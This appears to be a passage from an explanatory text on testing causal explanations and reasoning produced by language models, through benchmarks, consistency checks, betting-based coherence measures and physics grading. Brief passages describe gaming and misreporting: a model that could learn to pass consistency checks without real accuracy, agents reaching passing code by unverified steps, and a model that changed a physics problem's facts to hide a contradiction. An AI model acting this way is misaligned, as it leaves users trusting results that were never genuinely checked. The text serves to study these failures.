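These ideas also give two ways to check an explanation from a language model. One is to ask the model whether each event in its pathway really causes the next, given the other stated causes. The other is to ask how probable each step is and calculate the score. Haghighat and Janzing tried the second on Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to explain how an imaginary person in the United States became homeless for a long time. Each event was supposed to be likely given the ones that caused it. The model's diagram showed five events in a row:

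1. A man developed schizophrenia at 19 and now, at 35, lacks steady access to medication.
2. He lost three jobs in two years because of his illness.
3. He ran out of savings and his landlord evicted him.
4. He had no family support, because his parents were dead and his only sibling had cut contact after a psychotic episode.
5. He has lived on the streets for more than 18 months.

In separate conversations, the model put the probabilities of the four links at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2. It put the chance of long-term homelessness in general at 0.0005. With the illness as the only root cause, the pathway score is

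1 − log(0.55 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2) / log 0.0005 ≈ 0.29

The weak link is the third, because an eviction does not explain why someone's parents are dead or why a sibling broke off contact. The illness could explain the break with the sibling, so an arrow from the illness to the loss of family support would make more sense. If the third link had a probability of 0.5, the score would be 0.59. The model's diagram also contradicted the list of arrows underneath it, which left out the arrow from the eviction to the loss of family support. The researchers chose this example because it was instructive, so it is not evidence of how often models make such mistakes.

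The score also depends on rough guesses. While estimating the last link, the same model produced a figure of about 0.2% for the share of the population that is homeless long-term, four times the figure used in the calculation. Using 0.2% would lower the score from 0.29 to 0.13. The weakest link would be the same, so the method is more reliable for finding where an explanation is weakest than for scoring it.

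A high score does not prove an explanation either. Haghighat and Janzing warn that the score does not verify the causal graph or the probabilities calculated from it. For example, someone who wrongly draws an arrow from the barometer's reading to the storm will give a low reading a score of 0.85, when the correct score is 0.

### Breaking a system on purpose

Checking a whole causal pathway requires knowing the true one. This is possible in computer systems because researchers can break them deliberately. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 500 cases this way in *OpenRCA 2.0*. They knew which fault they had introduced, so they could follow its effects forward from one service (a program within the system) to the next until they reached the symptom. Earlier datasets labelled only the root cause, and Riddell and colleagues likewise criticised existing measures for ignoring the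 path.

*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026) is a set of 500 cases from train-ticket and hotel booking systems and a demonstration online shop. The longest path in each case runs through 3.46 services on average. The selection process dropped cases whose causal graphs contained loops, so the set excludes faults that make themselves worse through feedback.

Fang and colleagues tested 11 language models and report these averages:

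| What the model got right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% |
| At least one correct root cause | 76.0% |
| At least one correct root cause, with a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |

So in about one in five cases where a model found a correct cause, it failed to connect that cause to the symptom by a verified path. The difference between 76.0% and 20.7% comes instead from answers that get credit only on the looser measure, because they name just one service when two are faulty or include a wrong service.

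Averages hide differences between models. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, compared ten combinations of model and agent software on an earlier benchmark of deliberate faults. The study used 500 of the benchmark's 1,430 cases. Those 1,430 came from 9,152 injected faults, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025). The table shows five of the combinations. Its last two columns give F₁ scores for the services and links the agent reported, counting only cases where it found the cause.

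| Agent software | Model | Cause found | Services | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| TaskWeaver | Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

When Sonnet, a stronger model, replaced Qwen in the same software, the share of cases in which the software found the cause rose by 10.8 percentage points. The score for links, which reflects how well the software reported the spread of the failure, hardly changed. The low scores for links may reflect missing links as well as false ones.

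Sonnet's advantage over Qwen was greatest in long chains. When the fault was two links from the symptom, Qwen found it 85.5% of the time and Sonnet 88.2%. At five links, Qwen found it 57.1% of the time and Sonnet 85.7%, although, judging from the percentages, there were only about 21 such cases.

Lu and colleagues also examined the runs in which these two models blamed the wrong service. In 54% of Sonnet's failed runs and 68% of Qwen's, the agent did not check the records of calls between services before claiming that a fault had passed from one to another. An engineer reading such a diagnosis can start by asking for those records.

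The true paths are partly a matter of judgement. Two reviewers each accepted about 97% of the draft paths and agreed on 97.4% of their decisions. But with so few rejections, they would have agreed on about 93.6% by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.59. They also reviewed finished drafts, which makes omissions easier to overlook.

Coding agents can also reach correct code by chaotic or unverified steps. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding that they did so in 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model.

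### Correcting one step of a failed task

When an agent fails at a task, the same kind of test can show which step was responsible. The tester replaces a step with a correct one and checks whether the agent then succeeds. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in both rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answered five, but the correct count was six.

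Correcting step 16 would fix the answer. Changing "five" to "six" at step 19 would also fix it, but step 19 only repeated an earlier mistake, which is why the definition specifies the earliest error. Step 12 needs no correction because the table was right. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIRCA* that tests based only on the final outcome often cannot distinguish the origin of an error from the steps that passed it on.

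In DeFA, Deng and colleagues' method, a language model maps how each step of a task used earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and traces their effects. It then judges whether a correct alternative was available at each step and would have led to success. DeFA does not rerun the task, so this judgment is a prediction about an intervention and can be wrong.

On Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, DeFA identified the exact step 52.7% of the time with the model GLM-5.2. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a best score of about 14% for models that only read the transcript. Tracing the links between steps seems to explain part of the difference, because accuracy fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues removed those links from the final judgement but kept the same candidate steps. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, even the full method found the right step only 17.2% of the time.

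Rerunning the task gives stronger evidence. *DoVer* (2025) edits the suspected step and runs the system again, and *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and repeats everything after it. Editing a sentence in a reasoning trace and generating a new answer applies the same idea to a single reply.

A successful rerun can still mislead, because models do not always produce the same output. If the agent would succeed in three of ten reruns with the faulty step left in place, one success after a correction proves little, while nine successes in ten would be good evidence. The replacement must also fix only the suspected error, because a new step that contains the final answer would make the run succeed wherever the mistake was.

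Researchers can also add an error to a successful run to test whether it is enough to cause failure, whereas correcting an error in a failed run tests whether it was necessary for the failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger collection called Who&When Pro was made by adding errors to successful runs and keeping only those that turned success into failure.

DeFA was 80.3% accurate on 300 text runs from this collection, but inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately, so it could not trace an error's later effects. In the two agent systems that recorded their reasoning, it found the inserted error in 100% and 95% of runs. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs from the first system, found it in 59%.

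On a different collection, a similar classifier scored 66% to GPT-4.1's 48% on inserted errors, but 20% to GPT-4.1's 55% on failures that arose naturally. The two groups also contained different kinds of task, which may account for part of the reversal. Xu and Gao did not test DeFA, and the untrained models they tested mostly ignored one of the accidental clues, the point at which the recorded reasoning stopped. Still, DeFA's 52.7% on Who&When is a safer estimate of how well it would find the cause of an ordinary failure than its 80.3% score.

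## Testing whether the explanation holds in other contexts

The shop runs its checkout in two other regions, each with its own database and payment host. In region B, an engineer made the same setting change, and the database slowed down even though the payment software there had no leak. In region C, the payment host's memory was just as full as in the original region, but nobody had changed the setting, and the database ran normally.

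So the database can slow down without a leak, and full memory does not always slow it. The model's explanation could still be true of the original region if full memory does more harm there, for example because the database has less spare capacity. The shop should compare the regions' hardware and traffic before it counts region C as evidence against the leak.

Hill called this kind of test "consistency", but the word is also used to mean that a person or a model gives compatible answers to related questions. If the shop words its question in five ways and the model blames the leak each time, the shop has learned that the model's answers are consistent, without learning anything about the database.

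### Predictions that survive a change of circumstances

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the comparison of regions into a statistical method. Predictions based on all the direct causes of an outcome stay equally accurate when other things change, while predictions based on a symptom usually get worse.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose X causes Y, with Y = 2X + noise. X and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has a variance of 1. Regression can predict Y from X or X from Y:

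slope of Y on X = cov(X, Y) / var(X) = 2 var(X) / var(X) = 2

slope of X on Y = cov(X, Y) / var(Y) = 2 var(X) / (4 var(X) + 1)

| | var(X) = 1 | var(X) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of Y on X | 2 | 2 |
| Variance left over | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of X on Y | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Variance left over | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Data from one place don't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because a regression can fit whether it predicts Y from X or X from Y. If data from a second place are added, and X varies by a different amount there, only the regression that predicts the effect from the cause stays the same in both places.

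When there are several possible causes, the method has three steps:

1. List every possible set of candidate causes, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether a single formula predicts the outcome in all contexts, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
3. Discard the sets that fail, and name as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

If the test wrongly rejects a correct set at most 5% of the time, the set of true direct causes survives at least 95% of the time. Whenever it survives, any variable common to all the surviving sets is a true direct cause. The method therefore has at least a 95% chance of identifying no false causes, though it may miss true ones. With only one context there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes.

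Investigators don't need to know what differs between the contexts, but they must not sort the data by the outcome or by anything the outcome affects. Peters and his co-authors divided 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and asked what led pupils to complete a degree. Of 8,192 possible sets of factors, 1,565 passed the test of whether the explanation held in both groups. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree had a clear effect.

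They also tried the method on yeast, using 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. It predicted eight effects of one gene on another that could be checked against a deletion experiment. Six of the eight were correct, while random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. The best rival method got two out of eight. With a looser standard for how well the formula had to fit, the method produced 21 pairs, of which only nine were correct.

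A false cause can also pass this test if the contexts are too similar. A low barometer reading predicts storms equally well in every town with a working barometer, so comparing those towns would not show that the reading doesn't cause storms, but including a town with a broken barometer would. The same problem arose with Hill's hospital patients, since every hospital that repeated the study would have repeated its bias.

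### When a true cause fails the test

In the earlier example, a thatched house burns only in a drought. If one summer in five is dry, on average 20% of thatched houses burn each summer. In a region where every other summer is dry, 50% do. Thatch alone therefore fails the test, even though it is a cause of the fires. Thatch and drought together pass, because a thatched house in a drought burns in both regions. Haghighat and Janzing call conditions like the drought "context" events, which control whether the effect of a root cause reaches the target.

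A true cause can also fail the test because something has changed how the outcome responds. In the calculation above, suppose the noise in Y has a variance of 4 in the second place. The slope of Y on X is still 2, but the leftover variance rises from 1 to 4, so the test rejects X. Peters and colleagues suggest that investigators who suspect this has happened in a few contexts accept any set of variables that is stable in all but a stated number of contexts.

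Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. Suppose an unmeasured factor H, with a variance of 1, affects both variables:

X = H + E

Y = 2X + H + noise

The slope of Y on X is then 2 + 1/(1 + var(E)). The slope is 2.5 in a context where var(E) is 1 and 2.2 where var(E) is 4, although one more unit of X adds exactly 2 to Y in both. One remedy is to look for a number c that gives Y − cX the same distribution in every context. Here c = 2 works, because Y − 2X is H plus the noise. But the search is slow with many variables, and it relies on H behaving the same way in every context.

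When its assumptions are wrong, the method may reject every set and so identify no cause. That result is a reason to find out what differs between the contexts before giving up on the explanation.

### Whether models revise a claim for a new context

Raising the minimum wage may reduce employment in one place but not in another. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models adjust their causal claims to such differences. They collected findings from 2,595 published economics and finance papers and matched 415 pairs of findings on the same or a similar relation in different settings. They gave each model the result of one study in a pair and asked it to predict whether the effect in the other was positive, negative, mixed or not significant.

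The 19 models were right 75% of the time on average, little better than the 70% they would have scored by copying the first study's result. On the roughly 124 pairs where the two studies disagreed, the models were right 44% of the time. Giving them the first study's result lowered their accuracy on those pairs by 11.5 percentage points.

Stronger models did much better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro right on 81% of the disagreeing pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 66%. Three economists who answered a small sample of the questions scored 47% on such pairs, while the commercial models averaged 36% on the same questions. Low human scores are not surprising, because chance or differences in method can make two studies disagree, as can context, and a description of the setting would not reveal chance or method as the cause.

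It is safer to ask a model to explain an event before telling it about a similar one. If the shop first tells the model that a leak caused last year's outage, the model may attribute this one to a leak too.

### Asking the same question in other ways

A consistency check compares several of the explainer's statements with one another, so it needs no answer key. The shop could use these:

| Check | What to ask | Sign of a contradiction |
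|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Did a leak slow the database?" and "Was a leak the reason the database slowed?" | Different answers |
| Negation | The chance that checkout will fail again this week, and the chance that it won't | The two don't add up to 100% |
| Reversed comparison | "Did the leak start before the slowdown?" and "Did the slowdown start after the leak?" | Yes to one and no to the other |
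| Subsets of the variables | How memory and delay are related, given the setting, and then given the traffic instead | Causal arrows that cannot both be right |
| Related probabilities | The chance of a leak, and the chance of a leak and a slow database | The second is higher than the first |

Each question should go into a separate conversation, because a model that can see its last answer may match it. The rewording must also keep the question's meaning. "Why did checkout fail?" and "Why did checkout fail today and not yesterday?" can have different correct answers.

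If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but the check does not show which. If they agree, both may still be false.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, ran a large reversed-comparison check on 12 models. One test had three lists of 20 items with dates, such as people's dates of birth. The models had to say which of two items came first, for every pair and in both orders. For each answer, the researchers drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. They then arranged the items in the order that seemed to fit the arrows best and counted the arrows that still pointed backwards:

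inconsistency = backward arrows / number of pairs

Twenty items make 190 pairs. A model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%. Finding the best possible order is too slow in general, so the researchers used an approximation, and the true figures may be somewhat lower than these:

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
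| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

Larger models were not always more consistent: the largest Qwen model did worse than a small Llama model on two of the three lists. In a similar test on American cities and states, many models made mistakes with negative longitudes, such as when judging whether −82° is east or west of −91°. Such a pattern helps show where the reasoning fails.

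Lin and colleagues also gave the models ten facts about a family of 11 people and asked for all the other relationships. DeepSeek-R1 made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. It scored 9.8%, and o4-mini scored 2.0%. Unlike the earlier scores, these count wrong answers, because the ten facts determined every relationship. A model could therefore score badly without contradicting itself.

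### Causal graphs that should fit together

A causal claim should still hold when the explainer considers a different set of other variables. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Self-Compatibility* for programs that infer causal graphs from data. They run the program on different subsets of the variables and check whether a single larger graph could have produced all the results.

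In their main example, a program looks at X and Y together with a third variable, Z₁, and concludes that X causes Y. It then looks at X and Y with another variable, Z₂, and concludes that Y causes X. The two results make different predictions about setting X from outside:

X causes Y: P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X)

Y causes X: P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y)

Both graphs could be correct only if X and Y were statistically unrelated, but they are related in the data, so at least one graph is wrong. Splitting the rows into halves and comparing the results would not reveal this error, because each result is stable however much data the program receives.

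The same check works on a language model's explanations. Suppose its answer to a question about the setting is that the slow database filled the payment host's memory, but its answer to a question about traffic is that the full memory slowed the database. The two answers reverse cause and effect, so the shop should trust neither yet.

Two different graphs can be compatible. Leaving out the database's delay shortens "setting → delay → errors" to "setting → errors", which is still correct. Leaving out air pressure makes the barometer and the storm look directly linked, so anyone who sees only those two should allow for a hidden common cause. The method accounts for both kinds of omission.

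Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. Faller and colleagues describe a program that ranks variables by a simple statistical measure, draws an arrow from each variable to every one ranked below it, and adds a possible hidden cause for every pair. Its graphs are always consistent with each other but give no useful information about causes. A program can also get the full graph right but contradict itself on some subset of the variables. In that case its assumptions have failed somewhere, so it may have found the correct graph partly by luck.

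### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Explanations often come with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the leak was to blame. These probabilities can contradict each other in ways that are hard to see. One way to measure the contradiction is to calculate how much money a bettor could make from it.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of a share's return on the next day. The model saw the returns for the previous 60 days, measured in standard deviations, and answered each question in a separate conversation. It gave these probabilities:

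- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 78.33%. Suppose the model had to buy and sell bets at its own prices, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. A bettor buys the first two for 40.00 and 38.33 cents and sells the model the third for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the bettor's two bets pays $1, which covers the $1 owed on the third. If it falls anywhere else, nobody owes anything. Either way, the bettor keeps the 3.34-cent difference, or 1.11 cents for each dollar of bets.

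A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that it is impossible to make one against a set of forecasts exactly when the forecasts are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits them all. The possible profit therefore measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, not how accurate they are. For example, someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent but almost certainly wrong.

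Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. For a probability p that something will happen and a probability q that it won't, their measure of inconsistency is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the total is wrong by 0.1 and the measure is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failure. If p is 0.89 and q is 0.01, the total is also wrong by 0.1, but the measure is 0.057. The formula gives more weight to errors near certainty, which makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than that between 50% and 60%.

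The table lists six of the ten checks. The third column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each one on questions from forecasting websites. The last two columns show how closely inconsistency correlated with inaccuracy across the models tested. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failed | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
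|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Both versions get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P is the average of its values with and without Q, weighted by the chance of each | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

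The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check predicted it poorly on the second. The researchers tested only eight models, with and without written reasoning, and better models may just do better at everything. Scores on a general knowledge test also correlated with accuracy, but less strongly (0.55 and 0.38).

Forcing forecasts to be consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to remove the profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies between them. This improved results on the check they had corrected for, but not reliably on the others. A forecaster can pass the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% every time, so a model trained on a few such checks could learn to pass them without learning anything about the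 world.

Newer models are still incoherent, but to very different degrees. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on 14 related questions about each of 100 combinations of share and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

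The researchers then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose because it seemed particularly coherent. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its forecasts less coherent, and some remarks increased the bettor's profit about tenfold. 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main problem. When they asked all 14 questions together, almost all the incoherence disappeared.

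That last result may help explain a more favourable finding in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models did very well on two checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. The paper compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible outcomes of one event. If the model gave those probabilities together, it could have made them consistent.

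The shop should therefore ask for the numbers together when it wants to use them, but separately when it is looking for contradictions. If the model gives them all at once, they may fit only because it made them add up.

### Whether a first opinion predicts its own revision

Someone whose current evidence leads them to expect to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. If a person updates beliefs correctly, their present belief equals the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. This is called the martingale property. New evidence can still change the person's mind, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the first opinion alone.

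He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this in six language models. A judge model, GPT-4o, read each piece of reasoning and estimated from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supported a claim at each step. The researchers then fitted a line through many cases:

change in belief = M × first belief + constant

M is the Martingale Score, and it should be 0. If it is 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% probability gains 6 percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 20%, since 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06. The updates then reinforce the model's initial judgments.

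The questions came from forecasting websites, an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to stick to their first view. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum's questions, which were mostly about values. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over long reasoning.

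Telling the models to think critically barely helped, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instructions. Debate looks more promising for forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative, though none differed significantly from 0. But on papers, every debate score was positive.

A positive score does not prove that the reasoning is biased, because a model may state its first opinion too cautiously. If claims it first rates as 80% likely are true 95% of the time, becoming surer is an improvement. The forecasting results count against that interpretation, because combinations of models and instructions with scores further from 0 also had worse Brier scores. At a score of about 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% to everything. This is only a correlation, so it does not prove that sticking to first opinions caused the errors, and He and colleagues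 acknowledge that they did not show the same link for papers.

The judge's estimates agreed fairly well with those of two people, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but each person rated at most 20 problems. The study also covered only the models' own reasoning, without any search for new evidence.

The score describes a pattern across many cases, so it cannot show that a single explanation is wrong. The shop could ask a model about 100 past outages, record the probability it assigns to its first suspected cause before and after it reads the logs, and fit the same line. If the initial probability predicts the change, the shop should be wary of confidence that grows as the model writes.

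Another version of the test is to ask a model the same question repeatedly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The probabilities it gave each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting it with five answers it had given in separate conversations removed most of the drift. The model received no new evidence, only its own earlier answers, so the settled probabilities could still favour a wrong answer.

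## Testing an explanation against physical limits and the recorded evidence

The defender of the memory explanation suggested that repeated requests from the payment host slowed the database. If so, the payment host must have sent enough requests to raise the database's delay from 20 to 200 milliseconds. The shop can check the database's log for these requests.

The mechanism in an explanation has to be physically possible at the size claimed, and the facts the explanation cites have to be in the record. An explanation can meet one requirement and fail the other.

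### Five checks on a mechanism

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, because one clear failure is enough to reject the mechanism as stated.

A reader can check an explanation's units without any other information. Suppose a model writes that 200 requests were waiting and the database handles 20 a second, so the wait was 200 × 20 = 4,000 seconds. The product is in requests squared per second, which is not a unit of time. Dividing 200 requests by 20 requests per second gives the right answer, 10 seconds.

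Checking an explanation against a conserved quantity takes some arithmetic. Energy can change form, but the total stays the same, and some quantities in computer systems behave similarly. For example, if a leak supposedly took 6 gigabytes in ten minutes but the payment host's total memory use rose by only 2, the explanation has to account for the 4 gigabytes that other programs must have released.

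An explanation can be tested on a limiting case, where one quantity is zero or very large and the right answer is obvious. The flagpole formula passes because it gives a shadow of zero length when the sun is directly overhead. A claim that the database's delay is proportional to the number of waiting requests fails because a request that arrives when no others are waiting still takes some time to answer.

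A cause must come early enough for its influence to reach the effect, and checking this requires distances or timings from the real system. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a database 3,000 kilometres away takes at least 30 milliseconds. Checkout cannot have been using that database while the delay was 20 milliseconds. Most influences travel much more slowly than light. If the payment host waits five seconds before repeating a request, its repeats cannot explain a slowdown that began one second after its memory filled.

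Order of magnitude usually costs the most, because it takes measurements and a model of how the system responds.

### How far the payment host could slow the database

Suppose the payment host normally sends 2% of the database's queries, and full memory doubled its traffic. In a simple model of a queue,

delay = time to answer one query on an idle database / (1 − load)

Load is the share of time the database is busy. Doubling 2% of the queries multiplies the load by 1.02, which multiplies the delay by (1 − load)/(1 − 1.02 × load).

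| Load before | Load after | Delay multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 91.8% | 1.22 |
| 97% | 98.9% | 2.83 |

At half load, doubling the payment host's traffic would raise the delay from 20 to 20.4 milliseconds. The host would have to send 46 times its normal traffic to raise the delay to 200 milliseconds. Even at 97% load, doubling its traffic would not triple the delay.

Several assumptions carry this result:

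- The payment host's queries take as much work as other queries. One badly written query can take more work than thousands of ordinary ones.
- The rest of the traffic stayed the same.
- Queries arrive at random, not in bursts, and wait in a single line.
- No query blocks the others. A host that is short of memory might lock some data and be slow to release it, which would hold up other queries without any extra traffic.
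- The database was not already almost full. Starting from a load of about 97.8%, doubling the payment host's traffic would raise the delay tenfold.

The shop can check the last assumption by measuring the delay on a quiet night. If an idle database takes 10 milliseconds to answer, the usual afternoon delay of 20 milliseconds implies a load of 50%. A load of 97.8% would require an idle database to answer in about 0.4 milliseconds.

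If the assumptions hold, doubled traffic did not cause the slowdown. The calculation does not rule out a lock, so the shop should check the database's records for one before rejecting every version of the memory explanation.

### Grading a rationale against a causal graph

Physics questions are useful for testing models' explanations because experts can write down the correct mechanism. For *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators with scientific or technical backgrounds drew a causal graph for each of the 3,062 multiple-choice questions in CausalPhys, linking objects, their properties and events. The questions are about images and short videos. Some ask what a scene contains, while others ask what will happen next, what would happen if something changed, or which action would achieve a goal.

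The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o then judged whether the reasoning mentioned each item in the graph and captured each arrow.

| Model | Right answers | Items mentioned | Arrows captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 59% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 68% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 66% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 35% | 49% | 17% |

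The models' explanations usually included the right things but left out most of the causal links between them. Each omitted link counts as a failure, so a short explanation can score badly even if every link it states is true.

The scoring also doesn't penalize invented causal links. Suppose the question is whether some cups will fit inside one another, and a model answers yes because they are the same colour. The answer may be right, but the mechanism is wrong. The model would lose credit for omitting the cups' shape but not for citing their colour.

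A training experiment shows more directly that answers can improve while explanations get worse. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 68%, but the share of arrows in the causal graphs that it captured fell from 21% to 9%. Part of that fall may be because training on answers alone shortened the model's reasoning. When trained on explanations written from the causal graphs instead, the model got 71% of the answers right and captured 26% of the arrows. The test set was a tenth of the benchmark, so the gain from 68% to 71% is about nine questions.

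The judge's labels seem reasonably reliable. On 320 examples, a judge model and a person agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. But that judge was GPT-5.4, so the agreement supports the method more than it supports the GPT-4o scores in the table. None of the models in the table is newer than 2025.

### Grading an engineering solution stage by stage

Another approach is to grade each part of a solution separately. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, collected 696 problems with diagrams from five subjects, including fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Models had to set out their solutions in eight stages:

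1. Describing the problem
2. Stating assumptions
3. Reading the diagram
4. Choosing equations
5. Reasoning from one step to the next
6. Doing the algebra
7. Interpreting the result physically
8. Giving the final answer

A judge model starts each stage at 10 points and deducts 2 for a small rounding difference, 4 for a unit conversion error, 7 for a wrong boundary condition and 10 for an equation whose units do not match. The system then lowers each stage's score according to the scores of the stages it depends on. If perfect algebra depends only on a choice of equation that scored 4, the algebra also gets 4. Finally, the system takes a tenth off the total for an impossible result, such as a negative absolute temperature or a broken conservation law. It also deducts points for repetition and for unanswered parts of the question.

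Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 out of 10 when Gemini 3.1 Pro read each solution once and scored all the stages together, but 2.9 with separate grading. Qwen3-VL-8B, the only other model tested, averaged 1.7 with separate grading.

Wasiq and colleagues attribute the gap to judges being too lenient when they read a solution once. That is probably part of the reason, but by their own figures the scoring rules matter too. Gemini's average rises from 2.9 to 4.1 if later stages do not lose points for earlier mistakes. It rises to 4.8 without the final deductions, which cover repetition and missing parts as well as impossible results. So a score of 2.9 does not mean that 71% of the physics was wrong.

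The reported correlation of 0.975 with human scores came from nine students who each rated four solutions and could see the automatic scores while doing so. Stage-by-stage grading is more useful for finding where a solution went wrong than for scoring its overall quality. In one fluid mechanics solution, for example, the integration was sound, but a mistaken assumption had led to the wrong equation.

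### When a model changes the problem

Impossible results are useful warnings, but a model can make one disappear by changing the facts. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a spring launches a ball along a horizontal surface from A to B. The ball then travels through an electric field as it climbs a quarter-circle rail of radius R to a point O. One model wrote that B was higher than A, although the surface was horizontal. This error led to a value of −gR for the square of the ball's speed at O, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. No real speed has a negative square. The model then set the electric field to zero instead of correcting the heights, which removed the contradiction but changed the problem.

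A second attempt at the problem had a less obvious fault. The ball has mass m and passes B at a speed of √(gR). Between B and O, gravity does −mgR of work on it and the electric field does 2mgR, so its kinetic energy must rise by mgR:

½m × (speed at O)² = ½mgR + mgR

The speed at O is therefore √(3gR). The model's solution listed the forces correctly and gave the right energy for the spring. It also correctly stated that the vertical forces on the ball cancelled, but it left out the work done by the horizontal part of the electric force, so it wrongly gave the ball's speed as unchanged.

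The model's answer, √(gR), has the units of a speed, and the path it gave for the ball after O follows correctly from that speed. If the radius grows by 10%, the formula gives a speed about 5% higher, the same increase as the correct formula gives. Only the energy calculation shows that the answer is wrong, so it is worth running several checks even after the first few succeed.

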